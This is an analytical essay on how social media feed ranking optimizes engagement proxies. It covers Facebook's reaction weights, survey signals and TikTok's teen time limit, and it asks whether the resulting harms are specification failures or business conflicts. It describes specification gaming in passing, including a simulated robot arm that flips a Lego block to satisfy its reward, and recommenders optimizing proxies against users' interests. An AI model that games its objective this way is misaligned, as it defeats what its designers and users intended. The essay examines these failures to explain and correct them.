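| 2017 | Facebook counts each emoji reaction as five likes |
| 2018 | It cuts reactions to four likes |
| Spring 2020 | For civic and health posts, it reduces the boost for predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares |
| 2020 | It cuts all reactions to one and a half likes |
| September 2020 | It cuts the angry reaction to zero and raises "love" and "sad" to two likes |
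| August 2021 | It expands tests that give less weight to comments and shares on political posts |
| July 2022 | It applies that change worldwide |
| April 2023 | It announces more weight on surveys for political posts |

Facebook's angry reaction is the clearest case. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts that drew it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Employees proposed lowering its weight in the feed ranking that year, but managers rejected this because they didn't want to treat some emotions differently from others. When Facebook later cut the weight to zero, people saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change.

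The fix had little downside because angry reactions were rare overall but common on the worst posts, so removing them from the ranking changed it mainly where it needed changing. People clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even when each angry reaction counted as five likes, they added only about 3 per cent to what likes contributed. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* gives a kinder account than Merrill and Oremus do. It points out that engineers had to give the new reactions some weight, and chose a high one because the emojis expressed stronger emotions than a like. That is a fair account of the original choice, but it doesn't explain the delay in correcting it.

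Other fixes met resistance because they might reduce MSI, a measure that Facebook had itself introduced as a correction. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed removing the boost for long chains of reshares across the whole feed. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

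Facebook then overcorrected on politics. According to The Wall Street Journal, Facebook first favored posts that users considered worth their time, but in late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board ordered the company to demote "sensitive" topics as far as possible. Views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of less trustworthy ones, complaints about misinformation rose, and users disliked the result. Facebook backed away from the harshest version. Meta changed its approach again in January 2025, and users who want to see less politics now have to change the default setting.

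### Does value cost engagement?

Engagement ranking keeps people on a platform. In the 2020 experiments, users who got roughly chronological feeds spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users. Companies therefore have good reason to worry about anything that might weaken engagement ranking.

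The best evidence that ranking by some value signals can eventually increase engagement comes from measures of quality, such as whether a post is clickbait. At both Facebook and YouTube, ranking by such measures reduced activity at first and increased it later. YouTube puts its eventual gain in watch time from demoting tabloid-style videos at 0.5 per cent over two and a half months.

This makes it hard to judge one of Facebook's best-known reversals. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, recounts how Facebook trained a model to demote posts that users would call "bad for the world", then cancelled the change because people used Facebook less. Use may have recovered eventually, as it did on YouTube, or people may open the app partly for posts they think are bad for the world.

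There is less evidence on surveys of individual posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used predictions of survey answers, and several said that at least one of their models correlated with long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this in 2024.

Meta has since published two results. In a test with more than 10 million users, the Reels model increased high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent, reduced low ones by 6.84 per cent and raised total engagement by 5.2 per cent. The engagement gain is large compared with the half a per cent of viewing time that Kuaishou gained from an entirely new recommender, but Meta's figure may include likes and shares, which are easier to increase than viewing time. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure. In the 14-day test by Bakhshi and colleagues, visits per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a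 margin of error almost as large as the effect. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36 per cent and "not interested" taps by 2.6 per cent. *USM* (2024), a study of a survey model on another deployed platform, found similar reductions of 1.75 per cent in reports and 2.57 per cent in dislikes.

So surveys clearly help companies remove posts that annoy people, without visibly reducing engagement over a few weeks. But companies mostly launch and publish changes that passed their tests, and a survey signal that improved ratings while reducing use would probably fail those tests. The published successes are therefore mostly cases where value and engagement moved in the same direction. Outside researchers have less reason to hide the other cases, and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time spent rose on X but fell on Facebook and Reddit.

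Bakhshi and colleagues also compared how well different survey questions predicted whether someone would return the next day. Using past behavior alone, their model was right 78 per cent of the time. Its accuracy did not change when they added the person's answer about whether a video was worth their time, but it rose to 83 per cent when they added the person's answer about whether they expected to come back to the platform for similar posts.

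A question about returning has an obvious advantage in predicting who returns, and the answers may partly reflect what people already thought of the app rather than the video. It is also a poor measure of value, because someone who can't stop using an app could truthfully answer "very likely" while wishing they weren't. A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict tomorrow's visits may end up measuring engagement again. The "worth your time" answers might still predict who stays for a year, but the study tested predictions only one day ahead, and Bakhshi and colleagues say it doesn't establish longer-run value to users.

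### Feeds ranked by chosen values

When a platform surveys users about individual posts, the company still decides what to ask. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested a way for users to decide what the feed should favor. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each of the 19 values on Schwartz's list. The user gives each value a weight, which can be negative, and the system adds up the weighted ratings to score the post. Engagement scores are also weighted sums, but they use clicks and replies instead of values.

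*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* re-ranked people's own X feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, and asked them to pick out the value-ranked version. The weight given to each value came from a questionnaire in the first experiment and from controls that people set themselves in the second. People could tell the feeds apart, but they found it harder as the ranking combined more values, until the difficulty levelled off.

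The researchers measured how far the new order departed from the original with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of posts:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Across 188 feeds, the average was 0.06, which means about 53 of every 100 pairs kept their order, barely more than the 50 expected from a random shuffle.

People can therefore express values that a feed then recognizably reflects, which is more than a yes-or-no survey can do. But recognizing their values in a feed doesn't mean people will use it every day, and on most platforms only a few per cent of users touch any ranking controls beyond following accounts. Meta found that 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, whereas 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. If value controls work the same way, most people will get whatever values the company sets.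 Bernstein and colleagues also point out that feeds already focus on the individual's enjoyment and take little account of what is good for a society. Letting each user choose doesn't solve that problem, since a feed that suits one person's values may still be bad for everybody else.

### Do companies fix only what customers notice?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses Facebook's feed to argue that fixing visible faults leaves the more dangerous ones in place. If customers dislike a feed optimized for clicks, the company has a reason to change the metric, so that fault won't last. An echo chamber lasts longer because each user likes what they see, but other people notice it and put pressure on the company. The remaining faults are those that people don't notice or don't trace to the feed. Wentworth expects repairs to create more of these hidden faults. For example, a platform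 that promotes official sources to fight misinformation may also spread official mistakes, which are harder to spot because so many sources repeat them.

The history of clickbait fits the first step, although it took several attempts to fix. YouTube's treatment of flat-earth videos fits the second step. People who watched these videos were satisfied, but YouTube says the videos worried advertisers, the press and policy makers.

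The 2018 change fits less well. Publishers, political parties and Facebook's own researchers had all described the problem by the spring of 2019, and many users had said in surveys that their feeds were getting worse. Yet the angry reaction kept its extra weight until 2020, and the change for political posts didn't reach the whole world until 2022. A fault can evidently be widely known and still last for years if the company thinks fixing it will reduce use. Unhappy users don't always pressure the company to fix it by leaving, since the students who would have paid to be rid of TikTok kept using it.

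Wentworth's claim about repairs has better support. MSI was meant to fix passive viewing, but it rewarded outrage. Muting politics was meant to fix outrage, but it hurt good journalism more than bad. People noticed both side effects fairly soon, so these cases are evidence that repairs cause new faults, but not that the new faults are hidden.

Some faults in feed ranking went unnoticed for a while, and others may remain undiscovered. Facebook used to demote a suspect post by halving its score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. The safeguard was failing on the highest-scoring posts, and users had no way to know.

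Facebook found that fault even though no customer had complained about it. It discovered the slow loss of activity from clickbait in a similar way, by keeping a group of users on a different ranking for two years. Companies can therefore find faults that customers don't see, but only if they spend money looking, and they have the most reason to look for faults that drive users away. Neither complaints nor a drop in activity would reveal a feed that made people slightly less well informed every year if they kept opening the app as often as before.

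## Is this a failure of specification, of business aims, or neither?

Facebook's ranking formula gave extra weight to the angry reaction until 2020, although the company's data scientists had linked the reaction to misinformation in 2019. People who cite feeds as a warning about AI call this kind of episode a specification failure, because the formula didn't capture what its makers wanted. Others think the company was protecting its business. Defenders of feeds reply that users get what they choose, and that critics dislike those choices.

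### Three accounts of the same feed

The argument that feeds fail because they optimize a poor proxy doesn't depend on trusting the companies. Kleinberg and colleagues divide a company's aims into making users happier and taking value from them, and their two-selves model includes only the first. The platform in the model still serves its users badly because it treats their impulses as preferences.

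Real systems also produce results that nobody seems to want. Narayanan's example is online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so if one person in a thousand clicks on a disgusting one out of morbid curiosity, the software counts the advertisement as a success. It doesn't count the people who leave the page at once, although losing them hurts the website.

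Facebook's engineers tried twice to correct what the feed optimized for, and both attempts may have failed. Their 2018 formula gave posts by close friends a bonus set by hand, which Narayanan reads as a deliberate attempt to counter the focus on short-term engagement. When reshares turned out to spread outrage, Facebook cut their weight to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan thinks this may have backfired too, since divisive posts reliably attract comments.

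The business account starts with advertising, which brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that companies tune feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they can sell. ProMarket (2025) adds that platforms can't charge users more for a better feed, and that weak competition gives them little reason to design around what users want. Employees' performance targets often depend on engagement, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, so an engineer who cares about users may still be paid to keep them scrolling. If this account is right, the ranking did what the company wanted, and the harm fell on users or the public.

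One of Facebook's tests complicates this account. In February 2018 a researcher almost entirely switched off the ranking for 0.05 per cent of users. Their experience got worse, but Facebook made more money from them, as Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) recounts. Facebook kept the ranking, so it can't have been maximizing immediate advertising revenue.

Tom Cunningham, who was also first author of the platform workshop report, says in *Ranking by Engagement* that executives care most about long-run retention and would generally sacrifice a lot of engagement for a small increase in retention. The explanation from business aims is therefore more convincing over years than over weeks. The company wants people to keep coming back, the feed achieves this, and some of what brings them back is bad for them or for others.

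Retention also supports the defenders of feeds, because people with ranked feeds keep coming back. Jonathan Stray, first author of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement is "not universally bad for users". Cunningham reports that when platforms asked users directly about hate speech, partisan posts and other "sensitive" material, they were often disappointed to find that users felt fairly positive about it. Critics who want less of this material may simply have different tastes from users. Facebook noted in a memo about forthcoming press reports that American polarization began rising decades before social media and had fallen in several countries where social media use is high.

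But a person's choice is at best evidence of what is good for that person, and it can harm others. Someone can be happy with a feed full of false claims about vaccines while other people's children catch measles. Choices can also mislead when people use a product because everyone around them does, like the students who used TikTok but would have paid to have it disappear from their university.

### Whose intention failed?

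A system can have a specification failure only if someone intended it to do something else, so the diagnosis depends on whose intention counts. The LessWrong forum post *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety* asks whether alignment was only ever about "making AI aligned with its corporate controllers".

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the two possibilities separate names. Direct alignment means that an AI system pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment means that it also takes account of everyone it affects. In their example, an imaginary developer called Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement and then finds that it increases political polarization. They give two versions of the story, with the same software and the same effects. In one, Mark "does not change course", which they call a failure of social alignment. In the other,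 he is "dismayed", and they treat the problem as one of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

Their example suggests a test:

- Whose intention are we asking about: the engineers', the company's, the users' or society's?
- Did the system score well on its objective while that intention failed?
- Would the owner change the objective on learning of this?

If the feed didn't do what the company intended, and the company would change the objective, the fault is in the specification. If the company got what it wanted and users were worse off for it, there is a conflict of interest. If third parties were harmed, economists call the harm an externality. And if only the critics are unhappy, nothing has failed, and their objection is to other people's taste.

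The answer can depend on whose intention counts, and anyone who skips that question may assume an answer without noticing. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). They cite feeds that promote extremist content as an example of a gap between the ideal and the other two. The ideal, they write, "would presumably be" to maximize engagement without radicalizing anyone. This is an assumption about what the company wanted. If it wanted engagement and was indifferent to the rest, its ideal specification was the same as its design specification. Rudner and Toner also note that a well-specified system can do harm when its designer is indifferent.

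Owners' statements about their intentions are weak evidence. Social Media Today reported that in January 2025 Elon Musk wrote that X's goal was to maximize "unregretted user-seconds", and that too much negativity was increasing the total time people spent but not the time they didn't regret. He promised a change soon. In June 2026 he said that X needed "a complete overhaul of the algorithm", according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). Regret may be hard to measure, or Musk may care about it less than he says.

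We learn more from what a company will give up. Suppose a company can choose between two changes. The first would remove 20 per cent of the posts that users consider harmful but reduce visits by 0.5 per cent, and the second would remove 8 per cent without reducing visits. If the company picks the second, we learn that it values half a per cent of its visits more than removing the other 12 per cent of those posts. We would have learned almost nothing from that choice if the second change had been the only option.

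The table applies the test to three cases.

| | Clickbait | Divisive posts | Compulsive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's intention | Failed | Partly failed | Mostly met |
| Users' intention | Failed | Divided | Failed for people who wanted to cut down |
| Owner's response | Changed the objective | Changed it where this cost little | Offered limits that did little |

### Clickbait

Clickbait is the clearest specification failure of the three. YouTube switched to watch time even though views immediately fell by a fifth.

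YouTube gave up less than that fall suggests. *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that watch time and session length translate directly into advertisements shown, whereas clicks on individual videos don't. The repair therefore doesn't prove that YouTube put its viewers first, but the diagnosis is the same either way, because clickbait was bad for both viewers and the company. Cunningham says the same pattern holds for spam, scams and misleading headlines. People engage with them but have a poor experience and are less likely to return.

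### Divisive posts

Cunningham groups partisan attacks with nudity, bad language and hate speech. Engagement ranking often amplifies this kind of content, which tends to bring users back, while clickbait drives them away.

Users' preferences are less clear. In the Twitter audit, the political posts that people rejected were mainly attacks on their own side. A user who wants the other side's insults removed and their own side's kept has a real preference, but few critics of feeds would want a platform to satisfy it.

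Facebook tried demoting posts that users called "bad for the world." Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that after the first version reduced visits, the team tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. So the company changed its objective when it learned of the problem, but it didn't adopt the version that reduced visits. A spokesman said that Facebook never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

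Politics mattered too. Two people told Roose and colleagues that Facebook restricted a tool for demoting "hate bait", meaning posts that provoke many hateful comments, after its policy staff found that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this and said that wider use could unfairly punish publishers for what their followers wrote. Cunningham thinks platforms don't want such content, because it upsets advertisers, regulators and their own employees, but also don't want to be seen removing it, so they prefer to demote it indirectly, using another measure that correlates with it.

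Divisive posts may also harm people who never use the platform. Korinek and Balwit would count this as a failure of social alignment when society clearly prefers a different outcome. But they stress that societies agree about only some outcomes. Nearly everyone would prefer feeds not to spread calls for violence. People agree much less on whether a furious post about immigration should rank below a calm one, and the person who wrote the furious post may think calm is the wrong response.

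Each answer fits part of the case. Facebook apparently didn't expect its 2018 formula to reward outrage, so the original error was in the specification. The company's later refusal to accept the losses from a fuller repair looks like a conflict of interest. Some of the remaining disagreement is political and would continue even if Facebook had no advertisers.

### Compulsive use

Someone who can't put an app down is valuable to the company that owns it, at least until they quit. A Facebook employee said in an internal training video that "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". The company's interests and the user's may therefore eventually converge, but habit and the fear of missing out can delay this for years.

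TikTok's time limit for teenagers suits the test because the company stated an aim and measured the result. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. In March 2023 TikTok introduced a daily limit of 60 minutes for minors, which they could easily bypass. According to the lawsuit, TikTok judged the limit by three measures, which included whether media coverage improved public trust in the company but not whether teenagers spent less time on the app. In a test of the limit, their average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, about 1.4 per cent.

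TikTok had also allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10 per cent. For a teenager trying to cut down, a reduction of that size would have meant the limit was working. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes a TikTok project manager as saying, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok says the lawsuit picks out misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context. If the quotes are fair, TikTok was willing to offer a limit as long as it didn't reduce use by much, and its interests clearly conflicted with those of teenagers trying to cut down.

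Yet a platform that does want people to stop can also fail. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a campaign of sleep reminders on a major short-video platform. The platform meant the reminders to reduce late-night use, but they caused a lasting increase in both late-night and total use. According to the study, the campaign temporarily changed which videos people saw, which gave the recommender kinds of responses it had never been able to learn from. The recommender used these responses to match videos to people more closely, and kept doing so after the campaign ended.

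The study does not establish whether those people were worse off. But the campaign failed to achieve its aim while the ranking got better at its own objective, so this was a specification failure, even though the profit motive had seemed enough to explain it. A company might not mind such a failure, but one that did would have to change what the recommender learns to maximize.

### The feed and the Lego block

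The standard examples of objectives going wrong come mostly from simulations and games. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, engineers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. Stacking is difficult, so the arm flipped the red block over instead, which put its bottom face on top.

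Anyone who watches the clip can see at once what went wrong. The engineers had one intention, which nobody disputes, and nobody profits from an upside-down block. The engineers could also say what they had left out. The red block's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block.

A feed has no equivalent of the flip. Each recommendation may be reasonable by itself, since the user was likely to reply to that post. Any harm builds up over thousands of posts and may be visible only in averages across many people. Rudner and Toner similarly distinguish crude failures, which usually become obvious before a system is released, from slow ones, which may appear only at large scale or after a long time. They put feeds in the slow group.

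People also do much of the gaming in a feed. Hagey and Horwitz report that political parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". They found the exploit and supplied the posts, so the ranking algorithm didn't need to find it.

Narayanan describes social media as a complex system, whose behavior emerges from users, creators and platform design together. He compares it to traffic, where adding a road can slow every journey even though no driver or planner wants that. He thinks it is a mistake to argue about whether people on Twitter are too negative or Twitter's algorithm rewards negativity, because each encourages the other. This makes it hard to say whose intention the system missed. The engineer wanted conversation, the political party wanted votes, and the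 user wanted to answer an insult, and all of them may dislike the result.

Kristina Lerman builds a general theory on this idea in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. A system is functionally misaligned when it works as designed but optimizes signals that systematically differ from what people value. Besides the bias towards quick reactions, Lerman blames feedback loops, in which people's behavior becomes the data that determines what they see next, and the collective effects of running these loops on millions of people at once.

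The best evidence for the loops comes from MusicLab, a 2006 experiment with no personalized ranking. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, listed by how many people had already downloaded them. Songs that happened to do well early on rose up the list and got still more downloads. The songs that became popular varied widely between groups under identical conditions, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. Popularity can therefore diverge from quality even without a sophisticated optimizer or a greedy owner.

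Lerman's theory is less convincing as an account of everything people blame on feeds. It traces both polarization and teenage mental illness to ranking, but experiments have found only small effects on polarization, and nobody has shown that ranking caused the rise in teenage mental illness. Giving all these problems one name also plays down the owner's response, which is the main difference between clickbait and TikTok's time limit.

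### What each diagnosis calls for

A company needs better measurements if it would change its objective once it knew better. Watch time, quality predictions and surveys are all such measurements, and they have worked where the company and its users wanted roughly the same thing.

User surveys don't solve the problem when the owner gains from the harm. Suppose a less compulsive feed would be worth $3 a year to each user and would cost the platform $1 per user in lost advertising. The company could learn about the $3 from a perfect survey, but switching would still cost it $1. It would switch if keeping the old feed cost it more than $1 per user in fines, damages or customers lost to rivals. Korinek and Balwit accordingly look to better engineering for failures of direct alignment, and to laws, social norms and markets for failures of social alignment. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and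 Google is one attempt to change the cost of the old design.

Engineers can still help by finding repairs that hurt the business less, as Facebook's engineers did with their second model for posts that were "bad for the world". If engineers could make a feed less compulsive without hurting the business at all, the platform's owner would have no reason to refuse.

Regulators also need to know which practices to restrict, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this requires a model of how users behave, even if profit is a large part of the problem. The sleep reminders show how a sensible-looking rule could backfire. Meta's settlement with the states includes break prompts for teenagers, and if its recommender keeps learning from what they do after a prompt, the prompts might end up increasing use. This is a guess based on one campaign on one platform, and the settlement's limits on teenagers'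 daily use should prevent the largest increases.

Lerman thinks that better prediction makes matters worse when the objective is wrong, and that publishing the ranking code doesn't protect anyone from the harm. Lerman wants legal limits on the optimization itself, arguing that extra terms in the score can't protect things like diversity of opinion or the stability of people's preferences. This argument is too pessimistic about extra terms in general, since adding predicted survey answers to the score has reduced the number of posts that annoy people. It is more persuasive about harms that arise between users and creators, because a score that predicts how one person will respond to one post doesn't measure those harms.

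If a feed gives users what they want, both on impulse and on reflection, and harms nobody else, there is no need for better objectives or new incentives. Someone who thinks the feed is trashy can build a better one and try to persuade people to use it.
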